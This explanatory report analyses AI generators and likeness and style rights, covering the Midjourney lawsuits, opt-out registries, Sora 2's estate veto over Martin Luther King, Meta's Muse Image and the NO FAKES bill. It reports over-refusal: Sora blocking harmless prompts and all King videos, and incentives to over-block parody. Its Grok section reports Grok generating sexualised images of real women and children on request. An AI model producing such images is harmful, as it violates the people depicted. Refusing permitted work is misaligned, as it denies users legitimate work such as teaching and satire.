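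Midjourney argues that its model learns patterns much as a human artist does, that this is fair use, and that any infringement is the users' doing, according to Graphic Policy's *Disney and Universal vs Midjourney takes its next steps* (2025). In July 2026 it asked for judgment on part of the case, arguing that a service isn't liable merely because some customers misuse it (MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026)). The studios replied that a March Supreme Court decision on internet providers still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

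In a side dispute over evidence of how often the model copies, Midjourney asked to see the prompts the studios had tried that did not generate the pictures in the complaint. A judge refused in June 2026, according to the legal commentary *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (2026), and Midjourney asked for a review. Without those prompts, the examples in the complaint show that the model can produce the characters but not how readily it does so.

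### Opting out through a registry

Some companies have offered exclusions that the law did not require. In September 2022 Spawning, a start-up founded by artists and engineers, launched a website where people could search LAION's collection for their own pictures and mark them as unavailable for training. That December, Stability AI promised to honour these requests in Stable Diffusion 3.

Spawning announced in March 2023 that its opt-out registry covered 80 million artworks. Individuals had opted out only about 40,000 of these through the website, and nearly all the rest came through platforms such as ArtStation and Shutterstock. Even if all 80 million were in LAION's largest collection, which had 5.85 billion pictures, they would make up only about 1.4% of it. In July 2023 a Stability executive told the US Senate that the company had received over 160 million opt-out requests.

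These figures suggest that how many pictures an opt-out covers depends on who files it. An artist had to know about the site, find each picture and repeat the process for copies on other people's pages, whereas a platform could register millions of pictures at once. Ars Technica also found that the site did not at first check whether the person opting out a picture had any right to it.

Stability did not publish the training data for Stable Diffusion 3, so artists couldn't confirm that it had kept its promise. The older models remained available with everything they had learned. The registry also dealt only with training, and no registry can stop users from adding a style to an open-weight model afterward. When Stable Diffusion 2 responded less well to Rutkowski's name, apparently because Stability had replaced the component that processes prompts, a user trained a small add-on to restore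 his style and published it in 2023.

In May 2024, OpenAI announced Media Manager, a tool meant to let creators specify how the company could use their work. OpenAI missed its 2025 target for the tool.

### A living artist and a living studio

OpenAI has also addressed, at least in part, artists' requests not to be imitated. From 2023, its image generator DALL-E 3 declined prompts for pictures in the style of a living artist. The company kept this rule when it added a new image generator to ChatGPT in March 2025.

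Within days of OpenAI releasing GPT-4o's image generator in March 2025, many people had posted family photographs redrawn in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation house behind *Spirited Away*. OpenAI told TechCrunch that it prevented imitation of individual living artists but permitted "broader studio styles". Ghibli's co-founder Hayao Miyazaki, who directed most of its best-known films, was alive at 84. Under OpenAI's rule, ChatGPT should therefore refuse a prompt that named him but could accept one that named his studio, even if both asked for much the same picture.

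The distinction has some merit, because hundreds of people drew those films and a ban on everything that looks like Ghibli would also block images that resemble other Japanese animation. But the rule protects a painter who works alone and not an artist who founded a company. OpenAI chose this boundary by itself. It gave no figures on how many legitimate requests the rule blocked and described no procedure for Miyazaki, or a user whose prompt was refused, to contest a decision.

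### Sora 2 and copyrighted characters

OpenAI began with an opt-out for Sora 2, its video generator. Shortly before the launch on 30 September 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was telling studios they had to ask for their characters to be excluded. Users were soon making videos of SpongeBob and Pikachu. On 3 October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised rights holders more detailed control over characters, similar to the opt-in that already applied to real people's likenesses. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big studios, replied that OpenAI, not rights holders, was responsible for preventing infringement.

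The limits on what Sora would generate then changed quickly. Users complained that it was refusing prompts for similarity to third-party content, including some they thought harmless. OpenAI did not publish a count of mistaken refusals. A company that risks a lawsuit for each character it lets through but nothing for each parody it blocks will tend to block too much.

In October 2025, a Japanese trade group whose members include Studio Ghibli objected to the opt-out on principle, telling OpenAI that Japanese law generally requires permission in advance and that a later chance to object does not excuse the infringement. It also asked the company to stop training on its members' work without permission. This went further than the change Altman had offered, which covered control over characters' appearance in videos but not training.

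An opt-in can benefit large owners such as Disney, which agreed in December 2025 to license more than 200 characters for Sora over three years and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The agreement excluded actors' faces and voices. The deal ended when OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was closing Sora, so there is little evidence of how licensed characters would have worked in practice. Other companies did not routinely adopt the opt-in. When the Chinese company ByteDance released its video model Seedance 2.0 in February 2026, studios again had to send legal threats before it promised stronger safeguards.

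### Should an artist have a veto over a style?

Since no law covers style, an artist's veto over imitations of their style would be a new right or a voluntary policy. Supporters first argue that a client who can get a picture in an illustrator's style for almost nothing may not hire the illustrator. UN News' *Artists face steep income decline due to AI, UNESCO finds* (2026) reports that artists are projected to lose significant income by 2028.

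American judges disagree about whether this sort of competition counts against fair use. In the Meta case, Judge Vince Chhabria thought that a flood of machine-made works could harm the market for human ones even if none of them copied anything. In the Anthropic case, Judge William Alsup compared the complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well produces competitors. The comparison ignores speed and price, since a pupil takes years to learn and then writes one book at a time. But substitution is a better argument for paying artists than for letting them veto imitations of their style. If a model can't imitate Rutkowski, a client can still ask it for a "dramatic fantasy oil painting" and not hire him. *Artists should receive retrospective payments for works used to train AI* (Ware, 2025) reports that groups representing more than 100,000 visual artists want back payment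 and an end to unauthorised scraping.

Consent is a better argument for the veto. Artists who publish their work expect others to look at it and learn from it, but they have not agreed to have their style offered as an option in somebody else's product. They may also care what is depicted in their style. In March 2025 the White House posted a Ghibli-style picture of a weeping woman being arrested by immigration officers, and no payment would have resolved an objection to that. Opponents can reply that human satirists have always borrowed styles for purposes the originators hated. That seems a good argument against blocking a style, but a weaker one against blocking an artist's name, since a company can stop accepting names in prompts without restricting what anybody paints.

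Artists and studios also differ in bargaining power. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) asks, in the case of publishers, whether the weaker side has an effective way to refuse. A single painter mostly doesn't. Disney could offer OpenAI copyrighted characters and credibly threaten to sue, while the Andersen plaintiffs are still waiting for a ruling on fair use.

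In *The Battle for Data*, a policy paper funded by Meta, Biga (2026) defends opt-out by arguing that developers can't negotiate a licence for every item. Biga adds that creators keep their copyright over outputs even when training is free. That helps when an output copies a character or a photograph, but not when an artist's complaint is about style. Collective licensing could avoid the need to negotiate over each item. The European Parliament endorsed it in March 2026, according to *Generative AI & Copyright* (2026), a summary by the collecting society Sacem Luxembourg. Collective licensing would get artists paid, but an artist who wants to refuse might still be unable to.

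The main objection to a veto is that artists rarely have a style to themselves. If McKernan could forbid imitation of her style, Kirbi Fagan, the similar artist from the erasure study, might claim the right to forbid McKernan's. Artists also learn by imitation. Van Gogh copied prints by Hiroshige and compositions by Millet, and a right to forbid imitation would have given them, or their heirs, a say over his work. Supporters can answer that the veto would bind only companies with generative models, not human painters. But people use these models to make their own pictures, so the rule would still limit some human artists.

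Some names also refer to more than one artist. "Bruegel" refers to a family of painters, including a father and son both called Pieter, and the son made his living partly by copying the father. A filter on the surname would block them all. Other names refer to a school, such as the Hudson River painters, and no member could speak for the others. A company can reduce these errors by matching full names and testing the effect on neighbouring artists, as the erasure researchers did with their lists of protected names.

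There is a reasonable case for letting living artists veto the use of their names as style prompts. This respects their objection to becoming a product feature and leaves the shared style available to anyone who describes it, but it barely protects anyone's income. A veto over the style itself would protect more income, but somebody would have to rule on who owns a style, which courts have avoided for good reason.

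### Dead artists and shared styles

OpenAI's rule covers only living artists. In the United States, Britain and the EU, copyright in a painting usually lasts for 70 years after the artist's death. An estate can therefore still object to copies, but the rule lets anyone imitate the style once the artist dies. Thomas Kinkade, whose style the erasure researchers removed, died in 2012. In October 2022, days after the Korean illustrator Kim Jung Gi died suddenly, someone released a model trained on his drawings and described it as a tribute. Many of his admirers were furious.

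Heirs could hold a veto for some years, but they may disagree with one another or mainly want to sell licences, and the artist may have left no instructions. The case for a veto is also weaker after death, because a dead artist can't lose commissions. For an artist long dead, such as Van Gogh, a veto would let whoever claimed to represent him take a widely used part of art history away from the public. A veto that lasted only a short period after death, and put the artist's written wishes before the heirs', would meet the objection in Kim's case without taking the work of long-dead artists out of public use. No company has announced such a rule.

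Communities have an even weaker position, because copyright is designed for individual authors. In 1998 an Australian court considered a textile company's copying of a painting by John Bulun Bulun, whose people, the Ganalbingu, hold the design sacred. The judge refused to recognise the Ganalbingu as owners of the copyright, but found that the artist owed them a duty to protect the work and that they might be able to go to court if he failed to act. The United States bans the sale of goods falsely presented as Native American, but that law doesn't stop anyone from copying the patterns and labelling the goods accurately.

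Neither approach gives a community a right to keep its style out of a model. Spawning's registry accepted pictures and websites, which doesn't help a community that wants to exclude a whole tradition that thousands of people have photographed. A company willing to consider such a request would first have to find out who can speak for the community. Members may disagree, since some may want the tradition kept out of models, while others who earn their living from it may want to use the models themselves.

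## Martin Luther King in Sora: a company gives estates a veto

A company called King, Inc. manages the estate of Martin Luther King Jr., the American civil rights leader who died in 1968. In October 2025 the company persuaded OpenAI to stop its video generator, Sora 2, from depicting him. OpenAI then offered other estates the same veto over a dead person's likeness, though painters' heirs have no such veto over a painter's style.

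### One rule for the living, another for the dead

When OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, it used an opt-in system for living people. A user who wanted to appear in videos recorded their face and voice in the app to create a "cameo" (later renamed a "character"). Under OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), only that user decided who else could use the cameo. They could withdraw permission at any time, and could see and delete every video that included them, even other people's drafts. OpenAI tried to block public figures who had not created one by filtering both prompts and finished videos, according to its *Sora 2 System Card* (2025).

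Neither document mentions dead people. Users soon found they could make videos of Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy, Kurt Cobain and Malcolm X, according to *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after disrespectful depictions* (The Public's Radio).

The journalist Niamh Rowe attributes the difference to the risk of lawsuits. American libel law protects living people, and most states also restrict the use of someone's likeness without consent. Ashkhen Kazaryan, a First Amendment specialist, told her that OpenAI was allowing videos of the dead to see what response it would get. The dead do have some legal protection, such as in California, where heirs own the rights to a public figure's likeness for 70 years. But Kristelia García, a law professor at Georgetown, told NPR that such laws vary by state and may not always cover deepfakes. She thought a company might therefore risk little by waiting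 until somebody complains.

The filters didn't fully enforce the rule for living people either. The actor Bryan Cranston appeared in Sora videos without his consent, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in response, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025).

### From a daughter's complaint to a veto

Videos that spread in October 2025 showed King stealing from a grocery shop, fleeing from the police and wrestling with Malcolm X. One showed him making monkey noises during his "I Have a Dream" speech, according to Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. following a request*.

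On 7 October Zelda Williams, the daughter of the actor Robin Williams, asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her father. Bernice King wrote that she felt the same about videos of her own father and added, "Please stop." OpenAI at first conceded only that the representatives of "recently deceased" public figures could ask it to block their likeness. It did not define "recently" when Axios raised the matter in *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage* (2025). Robin Williams had been dead for 11 years and Martin Luther King for 57.

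On 16 October, OpenAI and King, Inc. announced in a joint statement that OpenAI had paused all videos of King at the estate's request while it strengthened its safeguards for historical figures. The company acknowledged "strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures", but concluded that a public figure or their family "should ultimately have control over how their likeness is used", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025). Under the statement, any estate or authorised representative could ask for a block, without the earlier limit to the recently dead.

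The statement left unclear who would count as a public or historical figure and whether families had to apply one by one, as Quiroz-Gutierrez noted in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2* (2025). The word "paused" also suggested that King might return. Three weeks later, other famous historical figures were still available, according to *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* (Munshi, 2025).

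OpenAI's last published rules for the app, *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), date from 23 March 2026. They still blocked living public figures who hadn't opted in, and they newly allowed users to animate photographs of family and friends after declaring that they had consent. They don't mention historical figures or estates, so readers could not learn from them that estates had a veto or who had used it.

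The next day OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora. It said it needed to focus and was short of computing power, and it did not cite the disputes over likeness (Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026)). The app and website closed on 26 April, and OpenAI set 24 September as the last day outside developers could use the model in their own products (OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*). Civil society groups complained that the closure gave no redress to people the videos had already harmed (Field's *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator, civil society critiques lack of redress* (2026)).

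Sora may return under another owner. In October 2026 The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported on OpenAI's talks with a start-up that makes AI video for film-makers. The start-up's founders include the Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg and Bill Peebles, who used to lead the Sora project. The two companies had not settled whether the start-up would get the weights (智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026)). If it does, King's estate may have to ask the start-up to block him too. OpenAI never said how it blocked him, but it probably used filters around the model, which aren't part of the weights.

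### Why should an estate speak for King?

The families' best argument is that the videos hurt living people. Kelly Carlin-McCall, the daughter of the comedian George Carlin, said she received daily emails about AI videos of her father and found them overwhelming and depressing. A cruel written joke about a dead man also hurts his children, but a video recreates his face and voice. Some viewers may also believe he said the words, and he can't deny it.

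Bernice King, a lawyer, also made a legal argument. She pointed out that her father was never an elected official and that his image is not in the public domain. She said many states let estates control a person's likeness for up to 100 years after death to prevent unauthorised commercial use. She also thought many of the videos were foolishness and "never rose to the level of free speech". Her point about free speech is more persuasive as a matter of decency than of law, because American courts protect a great deal of foolish speech.

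Courts have drawn a rough line between selling a dead person's image and telling their story. In 1982 Georgia's highest court let King's representatives act against a company that sold plastic busts of him. But the Harvard law professor Joseph Singer describes a 2016 case in which a federal appeals court held that the shop chain Target could sell books, films and a plaque honouring Rosa Parks, another civil rights leader, despite the objections of the institute that sued. A plaque is not so different from a bust, so the line is hard to apply. It is even harder to apply to Sora, because OpenAI ran a commercial service while its users were mostly making jokes.

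Free speech scholars worry about letting people forbid portrayals of themselves. Thomas Kadri, a law professor, starts from the common intuition that Mark Zuckerberg should not have been able to block *The Social Network*, a film about him, and looks for a principle that would explain why. Marc Blitz argued in 2020 that the First Amendment presumptively protects deepfakes, though he accepts that the government may regulate some of them (Munshi).

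The First Amendment restricts the government, not OpenAI, so the company was probably free to grant the veto. A user who wants to mock King can still hire an actor or use another company's model. This is a good reply to the free-speech objection as long as companies have different rules, but a weaker one if all the large companies adopt the same veto. A film-maker with little money would then have few other ways to stage a realistic historical scene.

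King's estate licenses his words and image, and in 2018 it approved the use of one of his sermons in a Super Bowl advertisement for Ram trucks. Many viewers found that disrespectful too. The makers of the 2014 film *Selma* had to write new speeches for King's character because the estate had already licensed the film rights to the real ones. Both cases mainly concerned copyright rather than likeness, but they suggest that giving an estate a veto protects its business as well as a person's reputation.

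### Satire, teaching and criticism

The estate complained about disrespectful videos, and OpenAI blocked all videos of King. The block applied both to someone who wanted to show King making monkey noises and to a teacher who wanted to show him writing his letter from Birmingham jail.

State laws limit what an estate can block. New York's statute on digital replicas of dead performers, which the state amended in December 2025, exempts parody, satire, commentary and criticism, as well as documentaries and historical or biographical works, even partly fictional ones. California's exemptions are narrower and don't protect a documentary that is meant to pass as an authentic recording and does so (Bigman, in *Publicity Rights Are Expanding in the Shadow of the First Amendment*). Congress is considering a national right over digital replicas, also with exceptions. OpenAI's statement listed none,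 so as written it could let an estate block depictions that a court would allow.

As worded, the offer also applied to people few would want to honour. Bull Connor ran the Birmingham police in 1963, when they turned dogs and fire hoses on marchers. His heirs would have had the same claim to a veto as King's, and a class that wanted to reconstruct the march could have been unable to show either man. OpenAI might have refused a request from Connor's heirs, but it published no grounds for refusal.

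The company could have relied on something narrower, Sora's existing filter for extremism and hate, which arguably covers racist ridicule of King. In OpenAI's own tests, this filter stopped 96.8% of the forbidden material and let through 99.1% of the harmless material. The test prompts may not have included anything like the King videos, though, and a filter that recognises slurs can easily miss a man making animal noises at a lectern. A complete block is simpler and more reliable. The loss is also relatively small in King's case, because teachers can show real footage of him, but it would be greater for someone who was never filmed.

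OpenAI does not seem to have measured how often these restrictions block legitimate requests. The system card gives rates of mistaken refusal in six categories, including violence and political persuasion, but none for historical figures. The company also did not describe a way to contest an estate's decision. It promised to notify users of enforcement actions and let them respond, which would help a penalized user but not necessarily a teacher whose prompt failed.

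### Families without lawyers, and families that disagree

Other relatives complained in the same weeks as Bernice King. Malcolm X's daughter Ilyasah Shabazz told the Washington Post that the clips of her father were deeply disrespectful and hurtful. OpenAI did not issue a joint statement after her complaint, though it had after King's. OpenAI's offer to other estates covered her family too, but they would have had to apply.

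Applying takes time and knowledge. Rosenberg, in *Forgiveness Before Permission*, objects that OpenAI left individuals and estates to search the internet for misuse and then ask for its removal. In October 2025 the app was still invitation-only, so a family without an invitation could not look for clips there. Henry Ajder, an expert on generative AI, told the BBC that many dead people have no well-known and well-resourced estate to represent them (PC Gamer's *OpenAI stops itself from generating 'disrespectful' Martin Luther King Jr. deepfakes*). The policy didn't explain who could act for someone who left no estate.

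A family may also disagree about what to allow, and King's has done so in public. In 2014 his estate, which his two sons controlled by majority vote, sued Bernice King for his Bible and Nobel Peace Prize medal, which the brothers wanted to sell against her wishes. When the truck advertisement appeared four years later, she and the King Center, the charity she runs, said they had not approved it. In the Sora case, she objected in public and King, Inc. made the request. They apparently wanted the same thing, so OpenAI did not have to choose between them.

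A company that did have to choose could follow whoever legally owns the rights. Ownership is fairly easy to check, but the owner may be an investor who bought the rights or a relative whom the others distrust. The company could instead let any close relative block a likeness, which protects the most hurt member of the family but allows one estranged cousin to overrule everyone else. OpenAI's reference to "authorized representatives or estate owners" suggests that it favors legal ownership. OpenAI did not say what would happen if two of them disagreed, and a probate court, rather than a content moderator, would probably have to settle the dispute.

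### Meta and public Instagram accounts

Meta, which owns Instagram, chose a similar default in 2026 and reversed it much faster. On 7 July it launched Muse Image, an image generator inside its chatbot. One feature let users generate pictures from other people's public Instagram accounts. Meta switched it on for those accounts automatically, so anyone who objected had to find the setting and turn it off.

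The actor Hannah Einbinder urged people to do so. On 8 July the talent agency CAA demanded that no third party use anyone's name, image or voice without "clear, documented consent" (Ray (2026), in *CAA Calls on Meta to Tighten Muse AI Likeness Protections*). On 9 July the actors' union SAG-AFTRA called anything short of a clear and conspicuous opt-in unacceptable. Meta withdrew the feature on 10 July. It said it had meant to offer a useful creative tool and give people control over their public content, but the feature had "missed the mark" (The Straits Times' *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash* (2026)).

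Meta took three days to reverse course, while OpenAI took 16 to block King. The larger difference is that Meta removed the feature for everybody, so a person with a public account and no agent got the same protection as a film star, even without knowing the feature existed. OpenAI kept its default for the dead and made exceptions on request. An opt-out can be reasonable when most people affected would agree or hardly mind, but both companies found out what people minded only after launch.

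Allowing depictions of historical figures by default is easier to defend than allowing a chatbot to redraw living Instagram users' photographs by default. Living users can be asked for permission, and the public loses little if a chatbot can't redraw a stranger's holiday photographs. Since nobody can ask the dead, an opt-in rule would leave the decision to estates and put most of recent history off limits until an heir agreed. The case for allowing these depictions still depends on the company blocking degrading fakes without waiting for a relative to complain.

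In both cases, the complaints that preceded a change came from people with famous names or professional representatives. This doesn't prove the companies ignored everyone else. Ordinary Instagram users also objected to Muse Image, and Meta may have reacted to their numbers as much as to CAA. But the agency and the union could get a statement into the news within two days, and King, Inc. could negotiate the wording of OpenAI's announcement. The family of a little-known dead person could only use the request procedure, and OpenAI published no figures on how many requests it received or granted.

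## The NO FAKES bill: a legal right over one's digital replica

The NO FAKES Act is a bill in the United States Congress that would give everyone a legal right over digital replicas of themselves, meaning realistic computer-generated versions of their face or voice. People could enforce this right in court, whereas OpenAI could change or drop its veto for estates at any time.

The main sponsors of the NO FAKES bill are Senators Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican. Their May 2026 version is the fourth in about three years, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June, according to Donaldson (2026) of the law firm Holland & Knight. On 30 September Blackburn asked the full Senate to pass it without a formal vote, a request that any single senator can block. Ted Cruz, a Republican who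 had supported the bill in committee, objected. He worried that it might apply to satire and to AI videos like those Donald Trump shares, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

The White House offered in June to back the bill and some child-safety measures if Congress blocked state AI laws, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026). Cruz told Trump that this package couldn't pass the Senate. The bill lapses unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

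### Who holds the right, and for how long

The committee's text of the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) defines a digital replica as a new, computer-generated and "highly realistic" representation of a readily identifiable individual. This excludes a cartoon of a singer, which is not realistic enough, and a human impersonation, which is not computer-generated. Everyone has the right, famous or not, but nobody is liable for a replica that resembles an obscure person only by coincidence.

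Living people can't sell the right, and creditors can't take it in bankruptcy. People can license it for up to ten years at a time, in a signed agreement that describes the intended uses in reasonably specific terms. A child's licence lasts five years at most, ends at 18 and needs a court's approval. Union contracts that deal with replicas are exempt from these limits.

When a person dies, the right passes to their heirs, who can sell it. It lasts ten years after the death. They can renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, if they show recent authorised public use of the likeness. The committee made this easy to show by counting recordings and films that are still on sale and in which people can identify the person. The heirs of almost any recording artist would therefore qualify for renewal as long as the songs sell.

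Heirs of people who died at least ten years before the bill becomes law would have 90 days after it takes effect to register on similar terms. Martin Luther King's estate could probably register and keep the right until 2038. The heirs of Bull Connor, the Birmingham police chief, might also qualify if a documentary that shows him is still on sale.

The bill exempts several uses of a replica:

- news, public affairs and sports coverage to which the replica is relevant
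- documentaries and historical or biographical works, even partly fictional ones, unless they give the false impression of an authentic recording
- genuine commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody
- fleeting or negligible uses
- relevant advertisements for any of these

None of the exemptions applies to sexually explicit replicas, and labelling a video as AI-generated is no defence. Under the bill, a film-maker could show King writing his letter from Birmingham jail without his estate's permission, which OpenAI's block on him did not allow.

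### When the maker of a tool is liable

Under the bill, a person becomes liable when they make an unauthorised replica available to the public, so a user who generates a clip and never shares it has not broken the rule. Donaldson's summary describes liability more broadly, as applying to people who produce or distribute such a replica.

The maker of a tool is liable only if the tool meets at least one of three tests:

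- Its main design purpose is to produce unauthorised replicas of one or more "specifically identified" individuals.
- It has only limited commercial use apart from producing such replicas.
- Its maker, or a partner acting with the maker's knowledge, markets it for producing them.

The maker must also know that the tool fits one of these descriptions, or deliberately avoid finding out. A general-purpose video generator normally fits none of them, and the bill then protects its developer from liability for replicas that users publish. An add-on that lets an open-weight model reproduce one singer's face would probably fit the first description, but the underlying model would not. A general-purpose generator could still fit the third if it were advertised for making fake videos of a named star.

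A voice-cloning app that copies whatever recording a user uploads may meet none of the three tests, because its maker has not identified a specific person. That is a large gap in a bill whose sponsors often mention scams against ordinary people, although the scammer who distributes the replica would still be liable.

| Who | Liable for | Minimum damages |
|---|---|---|
| User or other publisher | Knowingly making an unauthorised replica public | $5,000 per work for an individual, $25,000 for a company |
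| Toolmaker | Knowingly offering a tool that meets one of the three tests | $5,000 per tool for an individual, $25,000 for a company |
| Platform that hosts users' uploads | Leaving a replica or such a tool up after a valid notice | $25,000 per work or tool after a good-faith effort to follow the takedown rules; without one, up to $750,000 per work, or $750,000 per tool |

Claimants can instead recover their actual losses plus the violator's profits, if the total is higher. Courts can also order the violator to stop and award punitive damages for wilful violations.

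### Tennessee's law and Denmark's proposal

The right of publicity is a state-law protection against commercial use of a person's likeness. The U.S. Copyright Office recommended a federal law on digital replicas in July 2024 because it found existing protection narrow and inconsistent.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, added voices to the state's existing protection. It also lets record labels act for their artists. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) notes a similar provision in the federal bill. Tennessee's rule for toolmakers applies to software whose primary purpose or function is producing a person's likeness or voice without authorisation. The software doesn't have to target a specifically identified person, so the rule might apply to the voice-cloning app that the federal bill seems not to cover.

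The federal bill would override state claims about replicas in expressive works, but it would preserve those that existed on 2 January 2025, including claims against toolmakers. It would also allow state laws on replicas that are sexual or relate to elections. Tennessee's ELVIS Act would therefore survive, while New York's amendments of December 2025 might not. A developer who is not liable under the federal law could still be sued in Tennessee, which supports the complaint by NetChoice, a technology trade group, that the bill does not create a uniform national standard.

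Denmark's government proposed a similar right in 2025 as an amendment to copyright law. It would let people demand the removal of realistic imitations of their face or voice, with exceptions for satire and parody, and would last until 50 years after the person's death. The proposal is aimed at sharing imitations rather than making the tools that produce them. The government planned to bring it into force on 31 March 2026.

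### Would a developer block a likeness altogether?

The federal bill gives the developer of a general-purpose generator little direct reason to block anyone's likeness, because the bill protects the developer from liability for users' replicas whether or not it blocks them.

The indirect incentives mostly favour blocking, though. As with copyrighted characters, a developer risks nothing by refusing a lawful parody. The exemptions depend on how somebody later uses a replica, which the developer can't know when it receives the prompt. A filter on singers' names would also help show that the company neither designed nor marketed its product for unauthorised replicas.

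The incentive is stronger for a company that both generates videos and shows them in a public feed, as OpenAI did with Sora. It would have to act on notices about videos in the feed, and each newly generated video is a different file that needs a new notice. Blocking the singer's name once would be cheaper than handling hundreds of notices. The company could unblock the name if the singer sold it a licence.

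The NO FAKES bill would probably encourage companies with their own feeds to use filters that block well-known people by default. It gives them almost no reason to erase anyone from a model's weights. An open-weight developer has even less reason to do so, since it usually doesn't host what users make.

### A satirical video, from prompt to court

Suppose a comedian wants a realistic video in which a living singer who is known for songs about poverty auctions a seat at his own concert. The bill's satire exemption would probably protect her if she posted the video, but the bill gives her no way to appeal if the generator refuses her prompt.

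The singer can send the video platform a notice, and so can his record label if it has an exclusive contract with him. The notice must identify the video and state a good-faith belief that it is an unauthorised replica and that no exemption applies. To keep its protection from liability, the platform must then take the video down as soon as feasible, tell the comedian, and remove later uploads with the same digital fingerprint, a code that identifies a particular file.

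Whoever sent the notice can also ask a court clerk for a subpoena that orders the platform to identify the user who posted the material. The sender must swear to the purpose of the request, but a judge doesn't have to approve it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned in *NO FAKES Act Has Changed and It's So Much Worse* (2025) that people already use a similar procedure in copyright law to silence critics.

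The comedian can reply with a counter-notice, which the sponsors added in 2026 to protect free speech, according to Senator Marsha Blackburn's office (*Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*). She has to sign it in front of a notary, give her contact details, explain under penalty of perjury why the video is satire, and accept that a federal court can hear the case. American copyright law has a similar procedure but doesn't require a notary.

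The platform can choose whether to restore the video, but it has to wait at least 14 days after receiving her counter-notice. If she posts on 1 June and the platform receives the counter-notice on 7 June, the video can return on 21 June at the earliest, when the concert may be over. If the singer sues before then, the video stays down while the case continues.

A comedian who loses in court owes the singer at least $5,000 plus his reasonable legal fees. She recovers her own fees only if she wins and the court finds that he sued in bad faith. Many comedians with a good defence would therefore give up before a judge heard it.

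### The case against the bill, and its supporters' replies

EFF joined the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups in a letter arguing that platforms would remove lawful videos without first checking them. The Council for Innovation Promotion, which campaigns for stronger intellectual property rights, had already called this fear speculation in its *Fact Check* (2026). It pointed to the bill's exemptions for news and satire and its penalties for false notices.

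Some of EFF's criticism overstates what the bill requires. In *Tell Congress*, Trendacosta (2026) writes that the right would extend to a person's "general style" and that platforms would have to filter anything that might be a replica. The bill doesn't mention style, and it only requires platforms to look for fingerprint matches to a file that someone has already reported.

EFF is right about the incentives, however. A platform pays reduced damages if it reasonably believed that a video was not a digital replica, but not if it reasonably believed that the video was satire. It would risk at least $25,000 to leave up a satirical video that earns it very little. The exemptions protect a comedian who can afford to argue her case, but they give a platform little reason to defend her video.

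The sponsors have raised the penalty for false notices from $5,000 in the 2025 version, the figure the Council for Innovation Promotion cited, to $25,000 per notice, or the victim's losses and legal costs if these are higher. Sending a notice without considering the exemptions in good faith counts as a knowing falsehood. Trendacosta still thinks the penalties are too weak to deter a malicious sender. They might deter an individual, but a large record label could treat $25,000 as a business expense, and the comedian would have to sue to collect it. The same penalty applies to false counter-notices. She would risk five times the minimum damages for the video itself if a court decided that she had not considered her claim of satire in good faith.

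People could also lose control of their likeness by contract. The coalition letter gives the examples of a background actor who signs a release on set and someone who clicks through a platform's terms of service. The bill addresses this mainly by banning the sale of the right during life, limiting contracts to ten years and requiring them to describe the uses. This would stop the most open-ended contracts, but an actor who needs the job may still have to sign a specific one, and sign again ten years later. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA nevertheless supports the bill, and collected more than 16,000 signatures for it. Its members can bargain together over replicas, which someone clicking through terms of service can't do.

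The last dispute is about small developers. EFF argued in 2025 that an allegation alone could force a new tool offline, and the magazine Reason warned about an earlier version of the bill that small businesses might be unable to afford compliance. The Council for Innovation Promotion replied that people whose tools are wrongly flagged would have clear legal recourse, and that artists create more when nobody can copy their voices.

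That reply is weaker for tools than for videos. To keep its own protection, a platform that hosts software must remove a tool after a valid notice, before any judge has considered whether the tool meets the three tests. The developer can send a counter-notice, but its standard statements are about whether something is a digital replica, so the developer would have to rely on the general wording about other legal defences. The provisions on penalties for false notices mention false claims that material is an unauthorised replica, but not false claims that a tool is designed to make such replicas. A large company could keep distributing its generator from its own website while it disputed the notice, but a small developer that depends on an app store might lose most of its users in the meantime.

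## Grok and the European ban on systems that make non-consensual intimate images

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and available on the social network X. In late December 2025, X added a button that let users edit any picture on the network by typing a request. Many people used it on photographs of women, or replied to a photograph asking Grok to undress the woman or put her in a bikini. Grok posted its replies publicly under the original pictures. Most of these women had no agent or estate to negotiate for them, and the strongest pressure on X came from governments.

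### Counting the pictures

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised pictures in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. The group took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million pictures Grok posted in that time, found that about 65% were sexualised, and applied that share to the total.

With a sample that large, chance could shift the 65% by less than one percentage point. The figure for children is less certain. It corresponds to about 100 pictures in the sample, so chance could make it a fifth too high or too low.

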